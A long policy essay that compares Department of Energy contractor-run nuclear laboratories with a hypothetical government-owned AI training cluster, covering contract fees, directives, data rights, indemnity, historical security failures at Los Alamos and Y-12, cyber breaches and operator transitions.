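An AI developer that won such a contract could put its best researchers in the subsidiary, where they would work only for the government, or keep them at the parent company and have them advise the cluster informally. The contract is structured for the first arrangement.

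### How the money moves

A national laboratory's operator spends the government's money from the start, whereas an ordinary contractor spends its own and then bills the customer. Department policy, which CustomsMobile reproduces, is to finance these contracts with advance payments and special bank accounts. The operator writes checks during the day to pay staff and suppliers, and the Treasury covers them overnight, so the operator needs almost no working capital, even at a site that spends billions of dollars a year.

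Because the operator draws directly on public funds, the department integrates the operator's accounts with its own. The operator must follow the department's accounting handbook and link its budget process to the department's. Each year it submits a statement of the costs it has incurred and claimed. The department's inspector general is responsible for audits but relies heavily on the operator's internal auditors for the detailed work. The department also decides what the operator works on through written work authorizations.

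Congress usually funds each contract through its own line in the department's budget. A training cluster funded this way would depend on annual appropriations, which might seem slow to a developer used to ordering chips as soon as it had the cash.

The government reimburses the operator's costs if they are allowable, which means reasonable, connected to the work and permitted by the contract's cost rules. The operator's profit comes from the fee.

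### How officials set the fee

To set the operator's fee, officials start with the fee base, the portion of the contract's costs used to calculate the fee. A schedule gives the maximum fee for a base of that size. Officials then weigh eight factors to set a fixed fee. If the contract has an award fee, which depends on performance, they multiply that amount by a factor for the type of facility. This raises the possible fee because the operator might not earn it.

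Fee rules are stricter for laboratories than for production plants. Officials must first consider whether the operator should get any fee. If so, they may offer no more than 75 percent of what a production site's operator would get, and they must take into account any benefit the operator receives from its tax status. These rules reflect the history of university operators, which wanted the scientific work more than the income.

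The department's guidance treats the award fee as the normal choice and generally discourages a guaranteed base fee. Officials should tie payment to measurable results and rely on judgment only where measurement is not feasible. They should also be wary of giving an operator a second chance to earn a fee it missed. If they do, an operator that missed a milestone by a year must get significantly less than one that missed it by a week.

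In fiscal year 2014, Los Alamos National Laboratory had a budget of roughly $2.1 billion, and the private consortium that ran it, Los Alamos National Security, could have earned a fee of about $63.4 million, or about 3 percent of the budget. In February of that year, a drum of waste packed by the laboratory burst in an underground repository in southern New Mexico and released radiation. The Department of Energy paid the consortium $6.25 million for the year, or about 0.3 percent of the budget.

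The consortium lost about $57 million, nearly all of its potential profit, while the laboratory's budget was largely unaffected. A fee cut hurts the owners without stopping the work, so officials can use it more easily than they can close a site. But because the penalty falls on the owners' profit, an owner that has large revenue elsewhere or values the contract for other reasons can absorb it.

The department can also reward laboratory operators for good performance with extra years on their contracts, up to a total of 20 years. In exchange for this arrangement, called an award term, the operator gives up some of its fee, usually 5 to 15 percent. In the department's example, an operator with a five-year contract that could earn 15 more years has its annual fee cut by 15 percent, or 1 percent for each possible extra year.

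Under one of the department's sample clauses, the contract starts at five years. Two consecutive ratings of "Outstanding" add two years, and each further consecutive one adds another year. A rating of "Excellent" leaves the length unchanged. "Good" removes a year, and "Marginal" or worse removes a year and allows the department to look for a new operator at once. For the most serious security or safety failures, the department can cancel up to three of the years an operator has already earned.

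This incentive depends on the operator wanting to stay. Universities and defense contractors generally do, but an AI developer might prefer the freedom to leave, especially if the work slowed development of its commercial models.

### Directives and the site office

The department instructs operators through directives. Each order that affects contractors normally has an attachment stating what they must do. The attachment binds an operator when the federal contracting officer adds the order to a list in the contract. Under the standard clause, the officer must first give written notice, and the operator has 30 days to explain how the change would affect cost, schedule and the rest of the work before the officer decides. The operator must also pass the requirement on to subcontractors whose work it affects.

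The process resembles regulation, except that under a management and operating contract the government reimburses the operator for compliance, while a regulated company pays for it itself. Every new security rule therefore comes out of the department's own budget, which gives the department a reason to think carefully before adding a rule, but also to put off an expensive one. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the department took until May 2003 to issue a new definition of the attackers its sites had to withstand.

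Federal staff at the site office supervise the operator from day to day. They negotiate the annual performance plan, approve security and safety plans, review large purchases and recommend how much fee the operator has earned. Only a contracting officer can change the contract or commit the government's money, so a program manager who wants a change has to go through one.

*FAR Overhaul* requires every contract to give the government broad and continuing rights to take part in technical and managerial decisions. How often officials should use those rights is a matter of judgment. In 1964 the Commission had about one employee for every 19 people in its program, while the department now has about one for every seven people its operators employ. Supervision has probably become more intensive, though the comparison is rough because many of the department's employees do other work, such as selling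 power from federal dams.

The government reviews each contract at least every five years. Officials ask whether a different operator could do meaningfully better, how a change would affect safety and national defense, and whether qualified companies would bid. According to the FAR, the government often has little ability to create competition for these contracts or to replace an operator. It would have at least as much difficulty with AI contracts, because only a few companies can train frontier models.

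### Equipment, data and inventions

The government owns the property the operator uses. When the operator buys a machine and charges its cost to the contract, title passes directly from the seller to the government. The operator has to maintain and track the property, but it generally pays for loss or damage only if its senior managers acted in bad faith or with willful misconduct, or ignored written instructions from the contracting officer.

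The standard data clause gives the government ownership of technical data and software that the operator first produces under the contract. The operator can ask permission to claim copyright and license the work, but the government keeps the right to use it. Data the operator developed earlier with its own money gets more protection, though the government can still obtain rights to use it when the operator brings it into the contract work.

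For an AI cluster, these clauses would matter more than who owns the building. Model weights that an operator trained under the contract would probably count as data or software first produced under it, but a training method that its parent company had developed earlier would not. Much would depend on records of who invented what and when, which fast-moving research teams do not always keep.

The rules for inventions are different. Until 1980 the government usually took title to inventions that contractors made with its money. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year let universities, other nonprofits and small businesses choose to own their inventions, subject to a license for the government. Congress allowed the department to keep title to inventions from its naval propulsion and weapons programs. The Act does not give large commercial operators the right to choose ownership, and they generally need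 the department to waive its claim. The rules therefore favor universities over the kind of company that now trains frontier models.

### Nuclear indemnity

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies would not risk losing their whole business to one reactor accident. The Act requires the Department of Energy to indemnify its contractors for public liability from a nuclear incident. Public liability means legal claims for harm to people and property outside the contractor's own operation, with some exceptions, including workers' compensation claims and claims arising from acts of war.

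The protection covers anyone liable for the accident, including subcontractors and suppliers that never signed a contract with the department. If radioactive material escaped because a valve failed, an injured neighbor could sue the operator, the valve maker or both, and the department would pay the defendants' liability and legal costs. Congress set the limit on this coverage at $10 billion in 2005 and provided for it to rise with inflation. If claims exceeded the limit, Congress would have to decide what further compensation to provide.

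The department pays even if the operator was grossly negligent. In 1988 Congress chose to fine careless operators for breaking nuclear safety rules instead of letting the government recover the compensation from them. Congress extended the Act in 2024 to the end of 2065, so the expiry date in the Department of Energy guide, the end of 2025, is out of date.

The Price-Anderson indemnity would be of little use to the operator of a training cluster. It covers harm from the radioactive, toxic or explosive properties of nuclear material, so it wouldn't cover harm from a stolen or dangerous AI model. A 1958 law allows the president to let certain agencies indemnify defense contractors against other unusually hazardous risks. Unlike the mandatory Price-Anderson indemnity, this one is discretionary, so a developer would have to negotiate for it.

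### Who does what in security

The contract leaves the operator to carry out most of the daily security work, and federal officials to decide what counts as enough.

| Task | What federal officials do | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the threat | Write the "design basis threat", a classified description of the attackers that a site must withstand | Designs its defenses against it |
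| Clearances | Investigate people and decide who gets access to secrets | Requests clearances, checks applicants' histories and reports concerns |
| Guards | Set rules on training, weapons and the use of force | Employs the guards, unless the department hires a separate company |
| Cyber defense | Set the rules and decide whether each classified system's remaining risk is acceptable | Builds, runs and monitors the networks |
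| Counterintelligence | Run the program and share intelligence; the FBI investigates suspected crimes | Appoints a counterintelligence officer, briefs staff who travel and reports suspicious contacts |
| Foreign ownership | Decide whether foreign owners, lenders or directors could influence the company | Discloses its ties and reports changes |
| Inspection | Survey the site regularly and send independent inspectors from headquarters | Inspects itself and corrects what others find |
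| Penalties | Reduce the fee or impose fines | Pays fines out of its own money |

The design basis threat comes first because the other measures depend on it. It specifies roughly how many attackers the operator should expect, what weapons and knowledge they would have, and whether an insider would help them. The department bases it on assessments from the intelligence agencies, whose sources an operator could not consult by itself. A site then tests its guards with mock attacks by a trained team that tries to reach the target. Each of RAND's security levels for AI also specifies an attacker, but a level has no legal force until a company or a government adopts it.

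The department decides who gets a clearance. The two main levels are Q, for the most sensitive weapons work, and L, for less sensitive material. The operator can refuse to hire someone who has a clearance, but it cannot clear someone the department has turned down. In an AI cluster, this would give the government a veto over the operator's staff, which would probably be its most contentious power because so many leading researchers were born abroad.

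Guards are the main exception to the ban on contractors using police powers. The Atomic Energy Act lets the department authorize contractor guards to carry firearms and make arrests. This gives a government site a legal advantage over a private data center, whose guards usually have little more authority than other citizens.

In cyber defense, the operator knows the network far better than the federal official who accepts its risk, so the official depends on the operator's description of its own weaknesses. Independent inspectors from the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments partly make up for this. Their office reports to the department's leaders and has no responsibility for producing weapons or research. It is harder for a site office to be impartial, because it wants its laboratory to meet deadlines as well as to stay secure.

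The Department of Energy writes the rules, pays for compliance, inspects the sites and punishes violations. Commercial nuclear power plants have a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does not depend on what they produce. Congress split promotion from regulation in the civilian industry when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because critics thought one agency could not do both, but the weapons sites kept the combined arrangement.

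### One requirement, from the order to the fine

If a laboratory stores weapons designs on removable drives, a department order on protecting classified information requires it to account for the most sensitive drives individually, so that a missing one is noticed.

The contracting officer notifies the operator that the order will be added to the list in the contract. The operator estimates that it will need more staff, new storage and new software. The department accepts the cost, adds the order and later reimburses the operator. The operator can also ask the department to approve another method that it thinks would give equal protection, or ask for an exemption.

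The operator next describes in its site security plan how it will comply. It might number each drive, keep the drives in locked rooms under named custodians, count them on a schedule, and block the ports on classified computers so that nobody can copy files to any other drive. Once federal officials approve the plan, inspectors can judge the operator against its commitments as well as the general order.

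Months later, inspectors check a sample of drives against the inventory and try to plug an unlisted drive into a classified computer. One port accepts it, so they record a finding. The operator must then work out why it happened, submit a plan to correct it and show that the correction has worked. If nobody has copied anything, the only further consequence may be a lower mark in the annual evaluation.

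If someone has taken secrets out through an open port, the contracting officer turns to the contract's clause on conditional payment of fee, which ranks security failures by the harm they caused or could reasonably have caused. A first-degree failure involves exceptionally grave damage to national security and costs the operator 26 to 100 percent of the fee it would otherwise have earned for the period. A second-degree failure involves serious damage and costs 11 to 25 percent. A third-degree failure covers lesser risks and costs up to 10 percent. The officer can consider whether the operator found the problem itself and how quickly it acted.

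The Los Alamos consortium could have earned $63.4 million in 2014. A third-degree failure would have cost it up to about $6.3 million, a second-degree failure between $7 million and $16 million, and a first-degree failure at least $16.5 million.

The department can also impose a civil penalty. Its enforcement staff investigate and send the operator a preliminary notice of violation. The operator can reply before the department issues a final notice, and can ask for a hearing after that. Congress originally set a maximum of $100,000 for each violation, which has since risen with inflation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. For several nonprofit operators, the law caps a year's penalties at the operator's fee for that year. In 2007 the department proposed fines of $3 million against the University of California and $300,000 against the consortium that had replaced it at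 Los Alamos, after police found classified files in the home of a subcontractor's former employee.

For a large operator, a fee reduction is usually the greater threat, because a single officer can withhold tens of millions of dollars. Both penalties, however, come after a secret is lost. They may make managers more careful, but they cannot recover the secret, and even the whole annual fee would be a small fraction of what stolen model weights would be worth to a rival state.

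### What the early contracts lacked

Dow Chemical became the operator of the new Rocky Flats plant near Denver in 1951 and made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons there until 1975. Under the principles that the Atomic Energy Commission gave Congress in 1951, the Commission was entitled to full information about an operator's work and whatever power of control it found necessary.

But those principles did not include any financial consequence for failure. The Commission could only give instructions, refuse to reimburse a cost or find another operator, and replacing the operator was hard at a plant that the weapons program needed.

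Congress and the department added the missing parts in stages. In 1957, six years after Dow arrived, the Price-Anderson Act replaced the varied indemnities of the early contracts with a general rule. Nonprofits gained patent rights in 1980, and the FAR added formal reviews in 1984.

Rocky Flats helped bring about the next change. Rockwell International took over from Dow in 1975 and earned award fees in years when it was breaking environmental laws. Federal agents raided the plant in 1989, and Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. Award fees were evidently not enough to make a contractor obey those laws when the officials who set the fees cared more about production than about waste.

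By 1991, Congress's auditors had been criticizing the department for failing to hold its operators to account. That year the department issued a rule intended to make operators liable for their own negligence, which went further than the usual terms of cost-reimbursement contracts. It later changed much of that rule and came to rely on withholding fees. A 1994 reform program put more emphasis on measurable results.

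Congress added the security penalties last, in an October 1999 law passed during an espionage scandal at Los Alamos. The law created fines for mishandling classified information and required every contract to provide for fee cuts after security violations.

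## Security failures at contractor-run nuclear sites, 1999 to 2025

### Wen Ho Lee and the Los Alamos downloads

The scandal that led Congress to add security penalties in 1999 centered on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos. American intelligence had learned in the mid-1990s that China had secret information about the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. A Department of Energy inquiry concluded that the leak had most likely come from Los Alamos and in 1996 named Lee and his wife, Sylvia, to the FBI as the most logical suspects.

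The FBI never established that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had given China anything about the W-88 warhead. In March 1999 he let agents search his office, and the search led them to a different offense. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) describes how, between 1993 and 1997, Lee gathered secret weapons data on the laboratory's classified computer system, moved it to the unclassified system, which outsiders could reach from the internet, and copied it onto portable tapes. He copied more than 800 megabytes, equivalent to over 400,000 pages.

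The University of California ran the laboratory and its computers, and had left a way for a single employee to move files from the classified system to the open one. The Department of Energy controlled Lee's access to classified information, and the FBI was responsible for the espionage investigation. Both agencies missed chances to stop him.

The government had credible information in 1994 that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, but nobody examined his computer. The Attorney General's Review Team, led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, concluded in 2000 that the FBI could have searched Lee's files at any time from 1996 to 1998, because he had no justifiable expectation of privacy on a laboratory computer. Agents held back because of bad legal advice and poor communication with the Justice Department. In 1997 the department's lawyers refused to seek a surveillance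 order. Both Bellows's team and the Senate subcommittee considered that decision wrong.

Lee also kept his access to weapons secrets throughout. The FBI had asked for this at first, because removing him might have alerted him to the investigation. In August 1997 the FBI's director told the department to decide on Lee's access without regard to the investigation, but the department did nothing until December 1998. Lee could still enter a vault that held 50,000 classified documents, and in 1997 he made one of his most damaging tapes. In December 1998 the department had contract examiners from the security company Wackenhut give him a polygraph test. They wrongly reported that he had passed, and the FBI nearly closed the case. Lee later said that the tapes, which the government never recovered, had still been in his office that day.

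The criminal case against Wen Ho Lee was weak. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, but none of spying. A senior Los Alamos official testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands, and the judge kept Lee in jail, where he spent nine months in solitary confinement. But many of the files had a lower security marking when Lee copied them, and officials classified them as Secret only afterwards. John Richter, a veteran weapons designer, testified that nearly all the information was already public. An FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee's honesty. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count and went free. The judge, who said the executive branch had led him astray, apologized to Lee.

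Bellows's team found that Department of Energy staff had misled the FBI about the basis for the case from the beginning. The team judged that the government had wasted "years investigating the wrong crime" (FAS Project on Government Secrecy, 2001). Both official reviews rejected claims that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity, but Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said it had been a major factor. A government that vetted AI researchers, many of them born in China, would face the same suspicion of ethnic bias, and a case as badly handled as Lee's could drive some of them away.

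### The advisory board and a new weapons agency

In March 1999 President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a panel of outside advisers led by former senator Warren Rudman, to review security at the weapons laboratories. Ninety days later, in *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, the board praised the Department of Energy's scientists but said the department's record on protecting secrets was the worst its members had encountered.

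The board blamed the department more than the companies and universities that worked for it. According to the Arms Control Association, which reprinted the report, the board traced the failures to the department's culture, structure and history. Earlier reforms had failed, and staff were resisting the latest ones even under intense political pressure. The board recommended moving nuclear weapons research and the care of the stockpile into a new, semi-autonomous organization.

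Congress largely agreed. The October 1999 law that introduced the security fines also created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency inside the Department of Energy that is responsible for nuclear weapons, nonproliferation and naval reactors. The NNSA opened in March 2000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) that large cost overruns were another reason for creating the agency.

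The NNSA took over supervision of the weapons contracts, but the operators stayed the same. GAO found that a series of prominent security incidents occurred at Los Alamos after the NNSA was created, and that improvements there had not lasted. The change in supervision had not changed how the laboratory's staff handled secrets from day to day. Congress had also given security staff at the department's headquarters and at the NNSA overlapping roles, which caused trouble later.

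Some people thought the government had overreacted. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, led a commission on the Energy Department's laboratories in 2000. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that he had expected to deal mainly with the security breaches and the department's harsh response, which partisan politics had partly driven. He found that the vitality of science at some of the country's best laboratories was also at risk. That matters for a training cluster because researchers who dislike the security rules can take jobs elsewhere more easily than weapons designers can.

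### Missing drives and a shutdown over disks that never existed

In May 2000, two months after the NNSA opened, staff at Los Alamos went to secure sensitive material as a wildfire approached and found two hard drives missing from a vault. The drives belonged to a team that responds to nuclear emergencies and contained information on how to disable nuclear weapons. Staff with access to the vault did not have to sign the drives out, so the laboratory had no record of who had taken them. Its managers waited more than three weeks to tell the department. In June the drives turned up behind a photocopier in an area investigators had already searched. The FBI found no sign of espionage, and prosecutors charged nobody.

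By 2004 the laboratory was tracking such drives and disks individually. On July 7 of that year, an inventory came up two disks short. A week later a laser partly blinded a student. On July 16 the laboratory's director stopped all work except what he considered critical.

GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes the restart, for which laboratory and federal managers sorted 384 activities by risk. They put 341 in the lowest-risk category, which covered office work and unclassified computing, and nearly all of these resumed by mid-August. The 18 most hazardous activities, including work with nuclear materials and classified disks, took until the winter or longer. Review teams listed more than 3,400 safety and security problems, and staff had to fix over 400 of them before work could restart. The shutdown formally ended in May 2005.

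The two disks reported missing at Los Alamos had never existed. The Associated Press reported in *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* that laboratory officials might have discovered this quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet. The inventory system did raise an alarm, but it depended on accurate entries by the people it was supposed to check.

The cost of the Los Alamos shutdown is unknown. The laboratory estimated $121 million and the NNSA estimated $370 million, which the agency considered an upper limit. The laboratory had not recorded how employees spent their time, so it applied a formula to average labor costs. It left out most support costs, which the NNSA included. The NNSA also counted a whole unit as idle until its last activity resumed. Because of the shutdown, Los Alamos could not supply a part to Sandia, so Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, components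 that every nuclear weapon needs.

The government paid nearly all of the shutdown's cost, because the contract allowed shutdowns for serious safety and security problems and federal officials had agreed to this one. The NNSA moved to reject $14.3 million of the costs. Even if the university had paid all of that, the government would have paid almost nine-tenths of the lower cost estimate. The NNSA also cut the university's fee for the year by about two-thirds, or nearly $6 million.

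Reimbursement probably made the director's decision easier. A private AI company that stopped its main cluster for months would bear the cost itself and might lose market position, so its managers would have a strong reason to keep the machines running while they investigated. But reimbursement also gives the operator less reason to prevent the problem or to keep the shutdown short.

GAO thought the underlying problem was that staff saw safety and security rules as an obstacle to science. It criticized the NNSA for planning to offer the next operator of Los Alamos extra contract years for a performance score of 85 percent, when Sandia's operator needed 90. The Department of Energy had decided in 2003 to open the Los Alamos contract to competition, and a consortium that included the University of California took over in June 2006.

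### Classified files in a contract worker's home

Four months after the new operator took over, local police searched a home in Los Alamos during a drug investigation. They found several hundred pages of what appeared to be classified documents and a flash drive holding images of others. A former employee of a laboratory subcontractor lived there and had spent months in a secure room scanning old weapons documents so that researchers could search them by computer.

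The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes how easily someone could remove the files. None of the ports on the room's classified computers were blocked or sealed, so anyone with access could plug in a flash drive. The computer racks were unlocked. The worker did not need to print anything, but the laboratory had given everyone in the room access to a fast classified printer, which colleagues could not hear running because it was too far away and the room was too noisy.

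Laboratory staff already knew that open computer ports were a security risk. After an earlier incident in 2002, managers bought racks with locks but decided not to lock the racks inside vaults, because they considered the vaults secure enough. In the spring of 2006, computer staff discussed by email how easily someone could plug a recording device into an open port, and they copied the federal site office. Nobody arranged a laboratory-wide fix.

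The laboratory also often let the administrator who ran a classified system serve as the officer responsible for its security, and so check their own work. In the replies to a laboratory survey of its organizations, 62 percent of the security officers could have been supervising themselves. The security officer for the network that included the scanning room oversaw about 150 users across 22 square miles, rarely visited the room and did not know about the scanning project.

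Federal supervision was thin as well. The site office had the equivalent of one and a half people to review the operator's classified computers, at a laboratory with more than 2,700 classified work areas. They read security plans but had no time to visit the rooms to check that the plans were accurate. Inspectors from headquarters normally came every two years, but they had not completed a review in about four. The 2004 shutdown and a pause in inspections while the contract changed hands had delayed them.

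After the Lee case, the energy secretary ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move secrets onto unclassified equipment, and to control ports that people could use to copy files. The department passed the order to the three laboratories under its Albuquerque office but never wrote the requirement into its own policy or the NNSA's, so it could fade when the secretary left. Seven years later, the weakness the order was meant to fix let a worker carry secrets home.

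The Office of Inspector General treated the worker's deliberate violations as the root cause. The worker pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation, and investigators found no evidence that a foreign government had obtained the files. In 2007, the department proposed fining the university $3 million, the largest fine it had proposed since the enforcement program began in 1996. It also ordered the new consortium to review its security.

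A developer could block the ports on a cluster's computers much more easily than Los Alamos could, because it would be starting with new machines. It would still need someone other than the system administrator to check that the ports stayed blocked.

### What an incident count can measure

Between October 2002 and June 2007, Los Alamos reported 57 incidents in which it lost or might have lost control of classified information. GAO counted 37 in the most serious category, which involved confirmed or suspected disclosure of weapons data. When laboratory officials pointed out that the number had fallen in the final year, GAO replied that the period was too short to show a trend.

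An analyst cannot turn this count into a failure rate without knowing how many chances there were for something to go wrong and how many failures nobody noticed. Los Alamos had about 87,000 classified disks, drives and similar items to account for before it cut the number to 4,472, and it destroyed an estimated 1.4 million old classified documents. A laboratory with that many items will report more problems than one with few, even if its staff are equally careful. A laboratory that inspects itself thoroughly may also look worse than one that does not. Some reported incidents turned out to be paperwork errors, and Lee copied files for four years without anyone reporting him.

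The larger difficulty is that there is no comparable group of privately owned sites. Private firms do not own nuclear weapons laboratories. Privately owned commercial reactors have armed guards but hold few secrets of comparable value. Defense contractors hold secrets and have lost some of them. In 2018, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from the unclassified network of a company working for the Navy. Nobody has matched such firms with government-owned sites that have similar secrets and attract similar enemies, so the record cannot be used to judge whether government ownership makes a site safer. It is more useful for tracing how particular controls failed, and the break-in at Y-12 is the clearest example of divided responsibility.

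### Y-12: three protesters and two contractors

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium and makes weapons parts from it. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through fences and reached the wall of the main uranium storage building. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and hit it with a hammer. They did not get inside, and no uranium went missing. The government spent about $150 million on security at the site that year.

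The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms worked but security staff failed to respond to them properly. One officer broke the rules by using a movable camera to check the area, and missed the intruders when they appeared on the screen. Another silenced an alarm without looking out of the window. Guards who heard hammering assumed that maintenance workers were on the wall.

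When a guard finally drove up, the activists approached his vehicle and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or stop them from walking around and taking things out of their bags. A supervisor arrived later and took control.

Security equipment at Y-12 was also in poor condition. A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been out of service for about six months. Another device had a broken feature that would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone. Technicians had tested only whether the device sent a signal, so they did not know how long the feature had been broken. The Energy Department required staff to begin repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category that allowed delays.

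The NNSA had divided the site's security between two companies that each reported to it under a separate contract.

| Duty | Who held it in July 2012 |
|---|---|
| Cameras, alarms, testing and repairs | B&W Y-12, the site's operator |
| Guards, patrols and guard training | WSI-Oak Ridge, a security company |
| Supervising both companies | The NNSA's site office |

The companies did not share information well. Guards starting a shift received no list of broken equipment and often discovered that a camera was out only when they tried to use it. During an $85 million upgrade of the site's security systems, the guard company raised many concerns and in some cases asked the operator to delay. The operator's project manager decided that many of these concerns could wait. The inspector general concluded that the contracts had divided accountability between the companies and made it harder to manage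 security as a single system.

But many of the failures happened within one company or the other. The operator alone was responsible for the broken camera, and the guard company for the officer who silenced the alarm. Combining the contracts would have made responsibility clearer and might have made it easier to get the camera fixed, but it would not by itself have made the guards more alert.

Federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, so they could have forced repairs. They told investigators that they could no longer intervene because of the NNSA's contractor assurance system, under which an operator monitored its own performance and the government relied heavily on the results. The officials believed they could not demand a repair as long as the operator had identified the fault and put a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look. One said he had instructions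 not to evaluate how the contractors did their work.

The site office's quarterly reports to headquarters drew on the companies' own assessments. The NNSA used those reports to give both companies high ratings, and senior officials regarded Y-12 as one of their best-performing sites. A headquarters inspection two months before the break-in was also favorable, but it covered only the alarms.

Cost-cutting probably contributed. The NNSA had dropped a planned barrier around the building before construction finished in 2008, and officials disagreed about whether the reason was money or the strength of the building. In December 2011 the agency told the site to plan for a smaller security budget. The guard company ended nightly patrols inside buildings, reduced roving patrols and planned to cut 70 guards.

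After the break-in, the NNSA temporarily halted nuclear operations at the site, gave the guard contract to the operator, B&W Y-12, and asked the company to explain why it should not lose its own contract. Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported that the company had 30 days to reply. The agency withheld roughly $12 million of the company's fee. Maintenance crews repaired the cameras within days, which suggests that the repairs had been delayed so long because they were a low priority.

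The guards were soon due to take a written knowledge test prepared by inspectors from headquarters. The day before the test, an inspector found a copy in a guard official's patrol vehicle, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General later reported. Managers had received the test by email for comment, without detailed instructions to keep it from the people who would take it. Inspectors had found a similar problem in 2004, when two Oak Ridge guards saw computer simulations of a defense exercise in advance.

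New equipment did not fix the coordination problem either. A later inspector general's review found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on physical security without properly integrating its systems, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, a commentary by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight.

The work at a frontier cluster could easily be split among more organizations than it was at Y-12. A developer might write the code, while a data center company maintains the building, a chip maker services the hardware and a security firm employs the guards. Government ownership would let officials put one organization in charge of all of them, but the government owned all of Y-12 and still chose to split the work.

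### Hackers and the department's unclassified networks

Cyberattacks on the Department of Energy have mostly reached its unclassified networks, which connect to the internet and carry email, payroll, purchasing and most open science. Some information on these networks is sensitive, though not legally classified. The department and its laboratories keep weapons secrets on classified networks that have no ordinary connection to the internet.

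In June 2006 officials told Congress that a hacker had stolen a file with the names and Social Security numbers of 1,502 people who worked for the NNSA. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Inquiry Report Relating to the Department of Energy's Response* (2006), the hacker took it from an unclassified system at the agency's service center in Albuquerque. The service center was a federal office, so the failure cannot be attributed to a laboratory's operator. Witnesses testified that staff had not fully informed the energy secretary or his deputy about the theft.

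In April 2011, attackers breached Oak Ridge National Laboratory through a fake email that appeared to come from its human resources department. A nonprofit partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organization Battelle ran the laboratory, whose staff did research on cybersecurity. About 530 employees received the email, and 57 clicked a link that used an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's web browser to install malicious software. Laboratory officials noticed data leaving and disconnected the site from the internet for several days. They said the thieves had taken a few megabytes at most, and nothing classified.

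In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, so they did not need an employee of the target to make a mistake. The United States later identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers chose a smaller number of them to explore further. The White House said they had broken into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The Department of Energy, one of the nine agencies, said the malware had reached only business networks and had not affected the NNSA's essential national security work.

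In July 2025 attackers used newly discovered flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint document-sharing software to break into organizations running it on their own servers. Microsoft blamed several groups based in China. The victims included the Department of Energy and its NNSA. The department said the attack had affected very few systems because most of its offices used Microsoft's cloud version, which did not have the flaws. Trade press later reported that hackers had also used SharePoint to enter the Kansas City plant, where Honeywell makes non-nuclear weapons parts for the NNSA. The SolarWinds and SharePoint attacks each hit government agencies and private companies through the same flaws at about the same time, and owning its servers did not protect the department from faults in software it had bought.

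These accounts come largely from the victims, who had reasons to play down the damage and may not have known its full extent. The department also does not have to publicize a breach of a classified network. Such networks are harder to reach, but in 2008 an infected flash drive carried malicious software onto the American military's classified network, which the government ran itself.

The inspector general's office reviews the department's unclassified cybersecurity every year. In 2006 it found that NNSA site offices were not making sure that operators followed federal security standards, a finding NNSA disputed. In later reviews, the office has repeatedly found sites with outdated or unpatched software and weak control over who can log in. Some weaknesses that the department corrects at one site later appear at others, partly because each operator runs its own networks and chooses much of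 its own equipment.

An AI developer could keep model weights on an isolated network like the ones that hold weapons designs. But if the government secured only that network and not the developer's office email and chat, a thief could still get many algorithmic secrets the way hackers got into Oak Ridge.

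## Changing the operator or the owner, 1992 to 2021

After the failures at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy put the laboratory's contract up for competition for the first time since the University of California took it on in 1943. In two other cases, governments changed both the ownership and the management of the business. The United States sold its uranium enrichment operation to private investors, and Britain took its nuclear warhead factory back from a contractor.

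### Los Alamos changes operator and keeps its staff

To keep the laboratory, the university joined the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms in a consortium called Los Alamos National Security. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*, the consortium beat a team from Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. It won the contract in December 2005 and took over in June 2006.

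The government still owned the buildings and equipment, and nearly all the staff stayed under the new contract. NNSA's *Management and Operating Contract for the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) required the consortium to offer a job to every career and fixed-term employee in good standing, except the most senior managers and people who chose to retire first. Those who transferred kept their base salaries and got benefits that federal officials judged substantially equivalent. If the consortium lost the contract, it would have to hand the site's pension plans to the next operator.

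The department allowed about five months and $13 million for the handover. NNSA's *Integrated Project Execution Plan for Contract Transition* (2006) describes how the consortium assigned each employee a place in its new organization, sent job offers from March 15, toured the facilities and decided which of the university's procedures to adopt, change or drop. Its schedule listed 913 tasks, and the university's listed 707. By mid-May about 95 percent of employees had responded to their offers, and Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) took this as a sign that a feared exodus was not happening. Some of those responses may have been refusals, but the laboratory kept running.

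This handover was easier than most would be, because the old operator was part of the new one. AI researchers can change employers more easily than weapons designers, so they might not stay even if the new operator offered them the same job at the same pay.

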